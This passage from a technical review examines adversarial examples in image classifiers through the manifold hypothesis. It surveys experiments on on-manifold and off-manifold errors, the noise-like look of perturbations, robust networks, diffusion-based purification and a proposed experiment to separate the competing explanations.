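| FONTS | 6 and 778 | 250 to 40,000 | Letter held fixed | Falls with more data | Fall with more data |
| Squiggles | At most 200 and at least 3,400 | 66 million | Recomputed | 1.25% | 5.2% of pictures |
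| Rendered objects | 21 to 54 and very high | 0.5 million | Object held fixed | 25% | 71% of correctly classified pictures |

All four experiments found on-manifold errors, but they differ in how common those errors are, partly because their manifolds differ in dimension. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the same network on spheres in fewer than 100 dimensions, their attack found no errors. The codimension was always one, so it can't explain the difference. A high codimension gives a network room for errors off the manifold, and these are abundant on FONTS and Squiggles.

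Robustness also takes more training data when the manifold has more dimensions. Madan and colleagues show this with two box-shaped classes that fill the whole space, so the codimension is zero. In 100 dimensions, a network needed almost 100 times as many training points as in 20 before it began to resist on-manifold attacks. In 500 dimensions, 10 million points were not enough. Even with enough data, a network may not be robust. In 20 dimensions, retraining one robust network from new starting weights raised the attack's success rate from 14 to 99 percent.

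The results on rendered objects fit the link between on-manifold errors and test error. Madan and colleagues tested seven networks. The two with the highest ordinary accuracy, 80 and 82 percent, failed after a small camera change in 53 and 45 percent of cases. The three with the lowest accuracy, between 58 and 64 percent, failed in 85 or 86 percent. A network that misclassifies a quarter or more of its test pictures is bound to make many errors on realistic images, so these results don't conflict with the rarity of such errors on Squiggles.

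Checking the labels matters only when classes touch. A small change can make a squiggle that nearly crosses itself actually cross, so without recomputing the label, Kindermans and Staats would have counted some correct answers as errors. The two spheres never touch, so the errors Gilmer and colleagues found are real errors rather than borderline cases.

In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Lin, Lau and colleagues replaced ImageNet photographs with the closest images a generative model could make, so that the manifold was known exactly. An on-manifold attack reduced their network's accuracy from 74.72 to 0.26 percent. What can be learned from this result is limited, because they had only 69,480 training images and assumed that the attack left the correct labels unchanged. Their comparison of training methods is more informative. Training against on-manifold attacks raised accuracy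 on unaltered images to between 78 and 81 percent, but accuracy under pixel attacks of up to 4/255 stayed below 0.3 percent.

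## When perturbations look like noise and when they do not

Some of a perturbation's noise-like appearance comes from the attack, not the network. FGSM and L-infinity PGD keep only the sign of each gradient entry, while an L2 attack just rescales the gradient.

Suppose a picture has four pixels, two on the object and two in the background, and the gradient is (0.9, −0.4, 0.02, −0.01). These are the two kinds of step, both with an L2 length of 1:

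| Step | Object pixels | Background pixels | Background's share of squared length | Rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.914, −0.406 | 0.020, −0.010 | 0.05% | 0.99 |
| Sign | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 50% | 0.67 |

The sign step puts half of its squared length on the background and raises the loss only two-thirds as much. Shamir and colleagues show the same contrast on an ImageNet photograph. PGD covered the whole picture with noise of nearly uniform strength under an L-infinity limit, but under an L2 limit it put most of the change on the object, especially around its edges.

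Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that taking signs also adds fine detail. For example, it turns a sine wave into a square wave, which has about 19 percent of its power at higher frequencies.

But the sign step looks like static only if the gradient already switches sign irregularly from pixel to pixel. If the gradient had been (0.9, 0.4, 0.02, 0.01), the sign step would have brightened all four pixels equally.

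### What each explanation predicts

That irregularity could come from random starting weights that training never changed, or from fragile features that predict the class but mean nothing to people. It could also depend on how the attack searches. A network may respond to both visible shapes and noise-like patterns, and an attack that changes every pixel independently may find the noise-like patterns first.

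| Test | Leftover random weights | Fragile features | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the perturbations of many networks | The static cancels | Patterns common to the networks stay | No clear prediction |
| Attack a robust network with the same search | Less static | Patterns that people can see | No change |
| Attack the same network with a smoother search | Static, unless the search suppresses it | Fragile patterns, unless the search suppresses them | Visible shapes |

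Static from one ordinary network fits all three.

### Splitting a perturbation into two pictures

Shamir and colleagues used an autoencoder's estimate of the manifold to split PGD perturbations into on-manifold and off-manifold parts, then stretched the contrast of each part to the full range for display. When the attack changed the classification of an 8 to a 2, the off-manifold part was hard to interpret, but the on-manifold part darkened the strokes that close the two loops. When the attack changed a 9 to a 7, the on-manifold part erased the bottom of the ring. When it changed a plane to a ship, the on-manifold part coloured the grass blue, like the sea.

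These on-manifold parts had little effect on the network's answer, but their direction is informative. A random perturbation would have an on-manifold part too, but we would have no reason to expect that part to open the loops of an 8. The digits therefore suggest that the network has learned something about visible shapes, which larger off-manifold changes hide. Leftover random weights would produce this pattern, because training does change the weights along the manifold, but fragile features would produce it too.

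The colour pictures are weaker evidence. Shamir and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 autoencoder only on planes and cars, so it never had to reproduce a ship or a bird. Any change it can make is a blend of 128 fairly smooth changes to planes and cars. Someone who knows the target is "ship" may see a patch of blue as the sea. A better test would be to have people guess the target without being told it, and to include random on-manifold changes for comparison.

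The off-manifold part of a perturbation can also be meaningful. When Shamir and colleagues restricted the attack to off-manifold directions and turned a 1 into an 8, the perturbation pushed the image toward having two black holes in the stroke, one near the top and one near the bottom, which is a sensible way to draw an 8. The on-manifold attack changed the width of the line instead.

### Robust networks and human observers

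Adversarial training changes how perturbations look much more. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) compares the loss gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The gradients are scaled and clipped but not otherwise processed. Those from ordinary networks look like noise, while those from adversarially trained networks follow edges and other visible features. Large perturbations made with an adversarially trained network often make an image look like a member of another class, while those made with an ordinary network make it look like a noisy copy of the original.

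Those perturbations were much larger than the ones used in training. But the size limit and the search were the same for every network, so the contrast must come from the networks.

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions that claims about robust networks and human vision rest mostly on looking at such pictures. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, measured the effect on people by showing each altered photograph for a fifth of a second and asking the viewer to choose among nine categories, such as dog, frog and crab.

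Perturbations made with an ordinary ResNet50 barely changed people's answers, while those made with an adversarially trained ResNet50 changed about 90 percent of answers at an L2 length of 30. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose it 60 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent by chance. Moving the photograph the same distance towards a real picture of the target category had no such effect, so the robust network's perturbations were unusually effective for their size.

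A perturbation of length 30 is about 200 times as long as the average of 0.15 that fools an ordinary ImageNet network, and amounts to about 20 brightness steps per pixel value if spread evenly. The experiment shows that the robust network's perturbations, unlike the ordinary network's, are meaningful to people. It doesn't show that people have adversarial examples in the usual sense, because people can see changes of this size.

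The resemblance to the target class depends more on a network's robustness than on how it was trained. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found it with randomized smoothing, which averages a network's answers over many noisy copies of an image. Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks directly to have meaningful gradients, and the networks became more robust.

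### Robustness off the manifold

Srinivas and colleagues argue that gradients look meaningful when a network is more robust to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones. Their first theorem is that the off-manifold share of a network's response to very small random noise, ρ, equals the off-manifold share of its squared gradient. So if a network barely responds to off-manifold changes, its gradient g lies nearly along the manifold.

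The proof is short. If the noise u has variance σ² in every entry, the output changes by about $g \cdot u$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(g \cdot u)^2\right] = \sigma^2 \|g\|_2^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[(g \cdot u_{\mathrm{off}})^2\right] = \sigma^2 \|g_{\mathrm{off}}\|_2^2$$

The measure ρ is the second of these divided by the first, so σ² cancels.

A second theorem concerns the best possible classifier, which knows the true probability of every image in every class. Its gradient is

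$$\nabla_x \log p(i \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid i) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\, \nabla_x \log p(x \mid j)$$

Each term on the right is the score of one class, the direction in which an image becomes more probable as a member of that class. Srinivas and colleagues assume that these scores lie along the manifold, so the gradient does too. The weights $p(j \mid x)$ add up to one, so any component common to all the scores cancels. If the background is unrelated to the label, the best classifier's gradient is zero there.

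The theorem's weak point is its assumption about the scores. Stanczuk and colleagues proved that just off a thin manifold, the score points almost straight back to it. This component cancels if all the classes lie on one surface, but not if each class has its own slightly displaced surface. The best classifier would then use the displacement, and its gradient would point off the manifold. Similarly, in Ilyas and colleagues' two-coordinate example, the most accurate boundary responds mainly to the direction in which the data vary least. The theorem therefore covers only tasks in which off-manifold directions carry no information about the class.

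It is also not obvious why robust training, which treats all directions alike, would protect the off-manifold ones more. Srinivas and colleagues explain this with a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, which splits into two parts:

$$\lambda\|g\|_2^2 = \lambda\|g_{\mathrm{on}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|g_{\mathrm{off}}\|_2^2$$

A network's output must have some slope along the manifold to distinguish the training images, so reducing that slope worsens the fit. If the images lie on the manifold, reducing the slope in directions off it does not worsen the fit.

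They tested this on CIFAR-10 by training ResNet18 networks with a gradient penalty, randomized smoothing or adversarial training, each at many strengths. They then moved images a fixed distance in random on-manifold or off-manifold directions, estimated with a 128-entry autoencoder. Networks with little or no robust training responded more to the off-manifold moves, which agrees with the slight off-manifold preference that Shamir and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures imply. Stronger robust training steadily reduced the off-manifold response while the on-manifold response stayed about the same. Beyond a certain strength, the on-manifold response also fell, and accuracy fell steeply.

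To measure how meaningful the gradients looked, Srinivas and colleagues compared them with the score of the data, which they estimated with a diffusion model. If $D(x, \sigma)$ is the model's cleaned-up version of an image x at noise level σ, the score is

$$\frac{D(x,\sigma) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares how an older image network, AlexNet, responds to two pictures. Similarity to the score rose with robustness, peaked among networks that were robust off the manifold but still accurate, and then declined. Networks trained on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels showed the same rise and fall.

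The comparison has a flaw, though. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can change an ordinary classifier's gradients at will without affecting its loss or accuracy. For example, adding the same function of the image to every class's output changes each output's gradient but leaves the probabilities the same. Srinivas and colleagues used the gradients of these outputs, and summed all ten for the main CIFAR-10 comparison, so part of what they measured may be unrelated to the label. An attack avoids this problem because it follows differences between outputs, so Gaziv and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that the perturbations themselves carry meaning.

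A perturbation can also look meaningful while lying mostly off the manifold, as the perturbations against Kindermans and Staats' noise-trained squiggle network did. So off-manifold robustness may help make perturbations look less like noise, but the gradient doesn't have to lie along the manifold for a perturbation to look meaningful.

### Coarse and fine patterns

Fourier analysis describes a picture as a sum of waves, from broad ones (low frequencies) to fine ones (high frequencies). White noise has equal power at every frequency on average, whereas photographs have most of their power at low frequencies.

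*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that the average spectrum of PGD perturbations on CIFAR-10 was flat for an ordinary network, like that of white noise, but concentrated at low frequencies for an adversarially trained one, like that of photographs.

A flat spectrum could come from leftover random weights, from fine, fragile features, or from the detail that sign steps add. It doesn't prove that the pattern is random, since a single bright dot also has a flat spectrum. Fine patterns can also be informative. In the same paper, ImageNet networks classified more than half of the test images correctly after a filter left only high frequencies that people can hardly see.

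The spectrum also varies with the dataset. Maiya and colleagues found that the gradients of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are weighted towards high frequencies, while those of ordinary ImageNet networks are weighted towards low and middle ones. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) places the peak for ordinary ImageNet networks at medium and high frequencies. Part of this disagreement may be about terms, because Maiya and colleagues count the whole lower half of the spectrum as low. If Maiya and colleagues are right about ImageNet, leftover white noise can't be the main source of the perturbations there. Low frequencies also wouldn't be enough to make a perturbation meaningful, because the perturbations for ordinary ImageNet networks don't look like the target class.

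Some of the fine detail comes from the network's design. Many networks shrink the image as they process it, often by applying a filter at every second position. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with a 2 by 2 filter, in which three weights are 1 and the other is −1. The gradient of the summed output repeats those four numbers across the whole picture, which makes a regular grid whatever the image shows. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) found that max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, adds more high-frequency detail to the gradients of a ResNet50 than average pooling does. The faint checkerboard in the squiggle perturbations may also come from the network's design rather than from chance or the data.

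### The average over 270 networks

If much of the noise in adversarial perturbations differs from one network to another, averaging the perturbations across networks should remove it. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) used 270 networks to generate perturbations for 200 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they attacked ten slightly noisy copies per network and averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations.

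Averaging 270 perturbations divides the length of their independent noise by about 16 but leaves any component they share at full length. If the shared component is a tenth as long as the noise in each perturbation, it is about 1.6 times as long as the noise in the average.

The averages showed recognisable objects. People who saw only the averaged perturbation, with its contrast raised, picked the photograph's class from a list of 20 with 80.7 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent by chance. Menn and colleagues didn't show people the perturbations from a single network, but tested both kinds on another network, VGG-16. Its accuracy was between 4.5 and 5.5 percent on the single-network perturbations and between 38 and 56 percent on the averages, depending on the attack.

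When the attack could aim for any wrong label, the average perturbation looked like the original object with light and dark reversed, which lowers the object's contrast. When Menn and colleagues chose a specific wrong label, traits of that class appeared. A hen got a larger, redder crest when the target was "cock", and a Siamese cat got orange fur and stripes when the target was "tiger". This worked for similar classes. For very different ones, such as a car and a snake, the networks made the change in different ways, so the traits tended to cancel in the average.

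The shapes also cause much of the drop in accuracy. With every pixel value changed by 0.02, perturbations from a single ResNet-50 reduced the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8 to 63.3 percent, while the averaged perturbations reduced it to 13.2 percent. Keeping only the part of the averaged perturbation on the object left accuracy between 32 and 37 percent. Keeping only the background part left it between 61 and 69 percent, although the background was larger.

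This is the best evidence that a typical perturbation contains a visible shape hidden by noise specific to one network. Random weights left over from initialization would produce such noise. But the 270 networks also differed in design, so averaging over them would also remove fragile features that only some designs use. Averaging over networks that differ only in their starting weights would distinguish between these two explanations, because it would cancel the noise from leftover weights and keep every feature that the shared design learns from the data.

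The surviving shapes show that a good deal of what the networks share is visible to people. This is surprising because the fragile-features view would lead us to expect shared patterns that people can't read. Such patterns may still be present beneath the visible shapes.

### Changing the search

Averaging removes static by combining networks. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, removed it mainly by changing the search. They used CLIP, which matches pictures with text, without any adversarial training. Instead of adjusting pixels directly, they wrote the image as a sum of components $P_r$ at many resolutions r, from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels:

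$$I = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\tanh\left(\sum_r \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\right)$$

They then adjusted all the components at once to make the image match a caption more closely. The tanh function keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.

This favours broad shapes, because one number in a coarse component controls many pixels, and its gradient is the sum of theirs. Suppose it controls 1,024 pixels, and each pixel's gradient is a shared 0.1 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise is ten times as large as the shared part at any single pixel, but in the sum, the shared part is about 102 and the noise has a standard deviation of 32.

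With captions such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland", the method produced recognisable scenes. Adjusting pixels directly gave the usual noise-like patterns. Adding random shifts, pixel noise and two more CLIP networks gave some structure, but coherent pictures required the components at many resolutions as well as the shifts and noise. Salvatore and colleagues had searched over individual pixels, and their samples from CLIP looked like noise for every caption.

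Fort and Whitaker also report that their images have the spectrum of natural photographs. This is weaker evidence of what CLIP has learned, because the coarse components bias the images towards that spectrum from the start. But the volcano must come from CLIP, since the method uses no other trained network.

A similar approach works on ordinary image classifiers as well as on CLIP. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a search that fixes the strength of every frequency at its natural value and adjusts only the positions of the waves. This produces natural-looking pictures for the classifiers' classes.

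These searches build whole images with no limit on the size of the change, so they don't show that the smallest perturbation could look natural. Near a flat decision boundary, the smallest L2 perturbation follows the gradient, whichever search finds it. A search that avoids noise has to change the image more, as Shamir and colleagues' on-manifold attack did. The choice of search can therefore explain how one network yields both noise and recognizable volcanoes, but not why noise reaches a wrong label with a smaller change.

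## What learned generative models can and cannot test

Kindermans and Staats's program generated squiggles, but nobody has a comparable program for real photographs. A learned generative model is the closest substitute. Researchers have used such models to search for errors among realistic images, to pull altered images back to the manifold, and to find the on-manifold directions at an image. Each use depends on how well the model has learned the manifold.

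### Searching the latent space for errors

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. Their main attack encodes an image as a latent code z, changes the code to raise the classifier's loss, and decodes the result:

$$\max_{\|z'-z\| \le \varepsilon} L\left(f(G_y(z')),\, y\right)$$

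Here $G_y$ is a generator set to produce images of class $y$. The table gives the accuracy under this attack and under ordinary PGD on the pixels.

| Images and training | No attack | PGD on pixels | PGD on latent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
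| ImageNet, ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |

For ordinary networks, the latent attack did better only on CIFAR-10, by two percentage points. It did far better against adversarially trained networks, but the two attacks' size limits weren't comparable. On CIFAR-10, the pixel attack could change each value by 8/255, while the latent attack could change the code by 0.1. Xiao and colleagues chose the latent limits by the quality of the decoded images, and they acknowledge that these images can be far from the originals. Adversarial training protects a network only against changes of about the size used in training, so a network that fails after a much larger change isn't necessarily weaker along the manifold. Ordinary PGD can move in any direction, including along the manifold, so it isn't an off-manifold attack. The ImageNet accuracies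 for the ordinary network are identical to those of Lin and colleagues, whose settings Xiao and colleagues adopted, so they add no independent evidence.

The correct labels are uncertain too. Xiao and colleagues assume that a generator set to "cat" always draws a cat, and they didn't ask people to check. *NatADiff* (2025) uses a diffusion model to search for errors, and its images contained more visual cues from the other class as they approached the classifier's decision boundary. Some errors found this way may therefore be images that people would also hesitate to label.

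A CIFAR-10 network trained on latent attacks kept 26.66 percent accuracy against them but only 3.21 percent against pixel attacks. Training on both kinds gave 28.54 percent against latent attacks and 49.77 percent against pixel attacks, about as good as training on each kind alone. So the weaknesses to latent and pixel attacks are largely separate, as the experiments on FONTS suggested.

Xiao and colleagues also ran a test with the same L2 limit for both kinds of direction. They calculated the principal components of each CIFAR-10 class and confined the attack to either the 500 with the most variance or the 500 with the least. An ordinary network kept 12 percent accuracy under the high-variance attack and 22 percent under the low-variance attack, compared with 5.27 percent when the attack could use every direction. This suggests that ordinary networks are more fragile in directions where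 images vary more. But 500 is several times most estimates of k for CIFAR-10, and the top 500 components include part of the middle band in which Li and colleagues found the gradient concentrated, so the test compares high and low variance more than directions on and off the manifold.

A similar test on an adversarially trained network, with 1,000 directions in each set, is hard to interpret. The accuracies were 58.74 and 66.43 percent, but the paper is inconsistent about which belongs to which set of directions. Both are also below the network's 73.22 percent accuracy against unrestricted PGD. That can't be right if the size limit was the same, because an unrestricted attacker can make every change that a restricted one can.

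Their theory, based on normally distributed classes, suggests the opposite of their main claim. Off-manifold perturbations raise the loss more than on-manifold perturbations of the same length, and the increase has no limit if the data have no variance in the off-manifold directions. However, the loss in this theory measures how improbable the altered image is, and an image can become very improbable without changing its label.

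### Pulling an altered image back

If a network fails on adversarial examples because they are off the manifold, moving them back should restore the correct label. Two defences from 2018 tried this. PixelDefend adjusts the pixels to make the image more probable according to a generative model. Defense-GAN replaces the input with the nearest image that a GAN can produce. (A GAN is a generator trained to fool a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones.)

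Both defences clean the image before classifying it, and the clean-up step is hard to differentiate, so the gradients that PGD needs are missing or misleading. Athalye and colleagues soon got past both defences with a method called BPDA. The attacker runs the clean-up step as usual but calculates the gradient as if that step had returned its input unchanged. This approximation is good enough if cleaning changes the image only slightly.

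Newer defences use diffusion models. They add enough random noise to the input to swamp the perturbation, then remove the noise step by step. *NADD* (2026) states the key assumption that the cleaned images come from the same distribution as the original data. The best-known of these defences, DiffPure, had a reported robust accuracy of 70.64 percent on CIFAR-10, but two later evaluations with stronger attacks put it at about 46 percent.

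Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, explain much of the gap by the random noise. An attacker normally prepares the perturbation without knowing which noise the defence will draw. They compared this with attacks that use exactly the same noise as the test:

| Attack on the purified classifier | CIFAR-10, up to 8/255 | ImageNet, up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
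| None | 86.0% | 67.2% |
| Noise unknown to the attacker | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| Noise unknown, gradients averaged over many draws | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Same noise in attack and test | 23.7% | 29.5% |

Most of the apparent protection therefore comes from hiding the noise. Perturbations made for two different draws of the noise had an average correlation of only 0.08, so a perturbation made for one draw did little harm under another.

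The remaining protection comes from compression. With the noise held fixed, purification reduced the typical distance between slightly different copies of an image from 1.00 to 0.24. Yuezhang and Wei explain this with normally distributed data. If each image moves a small step h along the score, the difference between two copies in a direction with variance v shrinks by the factor

$$1 - \frac{h}{v}$$

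With h = 0.009, a difference along a direction with variance 1 keeps 99 percent of its length, while one along a direction with variance 0.01 keeps 10 percent. Purification therefore mainly shrinks the off-manifold part of a perturbation.

They then predicted robust accuracy from how much purification shrinks a perturbation. If it shrinks one to a quarter of its length, the classifier only has to withstand that quarter. Three versions of the purifier shrank random perturbations to 0.195, 0.231 and 0.281 of their original length. Using these ratios and the classifier's own distances to errors, they predicted accuracies of 40.9, 26.0 and 10.6 percent. The measured accuracies were 34.9, 23.7 and 10.9 percent.

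This agreement doesn't show that adversarial perturbations are unusually orthogonal to the manifold. A purifier that shrinks off-manifold differences would weaken a perturbation in a random direction just as much.

A failed purification is also ambiguous. If the purifier always returned the nearest point on the true manifold and the classifier still gave the wrong label, the error would be on a realistic image, at most twice as far from the original as the adversarial example was. Such failures would be evidence against the hypothesis that all errors come from leaving the manifold. But a real purifier may return an image slightly off the true manifold. The fault then lies in the learned manifold, and the failure is not evidence against the hypothesis.

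Diffusion purifiers don't return the nearest point on the manifold. In Yuezhang and Wei's tests on CIFAR-10, purification increased the L2 distance between adversarial examples and the original images from 1.08 to 3.64. An attacker who knows the noise can also favour perturbations that the purifier barely shrinks, which should lie mostly along the manifold. The failures with fixed noise probably come from both errors on the manifold and imperfect purification, and nobody can separate the two without knowing the true manifold.

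### Reading off the on-manifold directions

A diffusion model can also be used as a measuring instrument, without cleaning anything. The useful quantity is the Jacobian J of its score. Take data on a flat manifold, normally distributed with variance v along it and centred on zero, and add noise of variance σ² in every direction. The score at x is then

$$s(x) = -\frac{x_{\mathrm{on}}}{v + \sigma^2} - \frac{x_{\mathrm{off}}}{\sigma^2}$$

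A small step along the manifold changes the score by $1/(v+\sigma^2)$ times the length of the step, and a small step off it changes the score by $1/\sigma^2$ times the length. With v = 1 and σ = 0.1, these factors are 0.99 and 100. These factors are the singular values of J, so the singular vectors with small values point along the manifold, and those with large values point off it. J gives all the off-manifold directions at each point, whereas the score alone gives only one, as Saito and Matsubara note.

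*Manifolds, Random Matrices and Spectral Gaps* (2024) works out the theory for flat manifolds and conjectures that curved ones behave similarly. Its experiments with networks trained on natural images support this conjecture. Text-to-image models often exaggerate the influence of the caption, which can push a picture off the manifold. Saito and Matsubara used the method to damp the off-manifold part of that push, which improved the pictures. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) relies on the same contrast between fast and slow changes in the score.

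The same split would give R for an adversarial perturbation δ without an autoencoder. If the columns of V are the k singular vectors with small singular values, then

$$R = \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\|V^\top \delta\|_2}$$

The noise level σ should be about as large as the perturbation, because a direction counts as off-manifold when images vary along it by much less than σ. A step of that length along a direction in which images vary more then leads to another plausible image.

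The size of J is a problem for large pictures. It has about 9 million entries for CIFAR-10 but 23 billion for ImageNet. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid J in *GeoEdit*. They make many small changes to the random noise from which the model generates a picture, run the model each time, and find the principal components of the resulting differences in the picture. They prove that these directions are close to the true on-manifold ones if the pictures lie close to the manifold and the manifold bends little. They also warn that J is less useful at very low noise, where the model mostly refines texture and its sensitivity spreads over many fine patterns.

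No published study appears to have used J to split adversarial perturbations. Srinivas and colleagues had a diffusion model but took their on-manifold directions from an autoencoder. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) finds such directions by taking small steps in a latent code, as Shamir and colleagues did.

The closest measurement comes from *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025), a study of how attackers reconstruct private faces from a face-recognition network. The study used the autoencoder inside Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model, to estimate 256 on-manifold directions for faces with n = 12,288. The on-manifold part of an ordinary network's gradient was 0.175 of the gradient's length, compared with 0.144 expected by chance. That makes R about 5.7,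 compared with 6.9 for a random vector, so the gradient was slightly less orthogonal to the manifold than a random vector would be.

### Classifiers that see only generated images

All these methods estimate the manifold of real photographs, so an error in the estimate can look like a property of the classifier. Training and testing the classifier only on a generator's output removes this problem, because the generator then defines the manifold.

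Bordt and colleagues did this with a variational autoencoder, an autoencoder that can also produce new images from random latent codes. They trained it on MNIST, generated new digits from codes with 10 entries, and labelled them with a separate classifier. They then trained a new network on these digits and calculated the exact on-manifold directions from the decoder. They found an on-manifold fraction of 0.31 for the gradient, which means that 10 of the 1,024 directions held about a tenth of the squared gradient. The average on-manifold direction therefore held about 11 times as much of the squared gradient as the average off-manifold one.

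The two parts of the gradient also looked different. The on-manifold part had a clear structure. For a 3, for instance, it marked where extra ink would complete an 8. The off-manifold part was a scatter of spots with no obvious relation to the digit. In 600 comparisons, people judged the on-manifold part more structured 580 times and never judged the off-manifold part more structured.

Much of that contrast comes from the generator. Bordt and colleagues point out that even a random on-manifold vector looks structured, because the decoder can only change a digit smoothly. The marks on the loops of the 8 are better evidence about the network, because a random on-manifold vector would mark them only by chance.

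They also raised n without changing k by enlarging the digits from 32 to 256 pixels a side. The chance value fell from 0.1 to 0.012, and the gradient's on-manifold fraction also fell but stayed above chance. They suggest that a network's gradient is harder to align with the manifold as k/n gets smaller. Their enlargement computes each new pixel as a weighted average of old ones, so the large digits still lie in a flat subspace of at most 1,024 dimensions. Leftover starting weights should matter most in this situation, because the data never vary in the other 64,512 directions.

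### A decisive test

An extension of this design could separate most of the explanations for adversarial examples:

1. Build generators with 5, 20 and 80 latent entries. Label each picture by a fixed rule on its latent code, leaving out codes near the border between classes.
2. Draw the same pictures at 28, 56 and 112 pixels a side, so that n changes while k stays the same. Across these nine combinations, the chance value of R runs from about 3 to 50.
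3. Train several networks on each dataset, attack them with PGD under an L2 limit until the label changes, and divide each measured R by $\sqrt{n/k}$. A result above 1 means that the perturbation is more orthogonal to the manifold than chance.
4. Repeat the training with the starting weights at a third and a tenth of their usual size.
5. Measure transfer between networks with the same starting weights but different training pictures, and between networks with the same pictures but different starting weights.
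6. Repeat everything after adding a faint pattern to each class in a known off-manifold direction.

One could check the measurements with a linear classifier on a flat manifold. Srinivas and colleagues explain that, with L2 regularization, the classifier's final weights are a combination of the training images. These weights have no off-manifold part, so R should be exactly 1.

The attack in step 3 should be able to combine on-manifold and off-manifold movement, because an attack restricted to one kind can miss errors that occur only when the two are combined. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* gives an example.

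| Explanation | R divided by chance | Larger n, same k | Smaller starting weights | Transfer between different starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary runs alongside the manifold | Well above 1 | Stays above 1 | Little change | Unclear |
| High codimension | No clear prediction | Errors get closer unless training data are dense | Little change | No clear prediction |
| Leftover starting weights | Depends on the size of the starting weights | Falls, because R levels off | Errors move away and R falls | Almost none |
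| High dimension alone | About 1 | Stays about 1, with less change per pixel | Little change | No clear prediction |
| Non-robust features | Rises when the faint pattern is added | Little change | Little change | High, along the added pattern |

The prediction for leftover weights follows from Melamed and colleagues' analysis. With the usual starting weights, the off-manifold slope stays about the same as n grows, and the on-manifold slope depends mainly on how far apart the classes are. R should therefore stay roughly constant, while its chance value quadruples between the smallest and largest pictures. Networks that share starting weights should also share perturbations, even if they trained on different pictures.

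Testing two other explanations requires extra measurements. If superposition is the cause, narrowing a hidden layer should bring errors closer to the data, and making some latent entries vary together should make adversarial examples transfer more between networks. If the cause is that each class fills too much of pixel space, errors should be closest to the data in the networks whose class regions are closest to random inputs.

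Bordt and colleagues' digits give a rough result for the first column. The fraction of 0.31 corresponds to an R of about 3.2, roughly a third of the 10 expected by chance. This is evidence against a boundary that closely follows the manifold, at least for these digits. But the figure is for the gradient of one class's score, and an actual attack might give a different value.

### What the generator leaves out

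Variational autoencoders blur fine detail. If non-robust features are fine patterns, the generator removes them before the classifier can learn them, and the test would wrongly make them look unimportant. The test therefore adds a faint pattern deliberately. A sharper generator would help, but Bordt and colleagues found that the best generators of their type need a latent code with nearly as many entries as the image has pixel values. When k is close to n, even a random vector lies almost entirely along the manifold, so R is uninformative.

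A generator with a connected latent space also joins classes that may be separate in reality. Leaving out latent codes near the border between classes restores a gap, but someone still has to choose where the border goes. Bordt and colleagues used another neural network to place it, so that network's mistakes counted as correct labels.

Most generators are themselves neural networks and may produce faint grids or textures that a classifier of similar design easily detects. A classifier that appears sensitive to the manifold could partly be responding to these traces. *When and how can inexact generative models still sample from the data* (2025) shows, however, that an imperfect generator's samples can stay on the true manifold if its errors mostly push them along it.

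Mahler, Berry and colleagues (2023) avoid neural generators in *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent*. They link training images by how close they are, then use the smoothest functions on the resulting graph to find on-manifold directions and to move altered images back to the manifold of their class. They found on-manifold images that fooled a classifier, so such errors aren't just a by-product of neural generators. But their method relies on each image having close neighbours, which are scarce in collections of photographs unless k is small.
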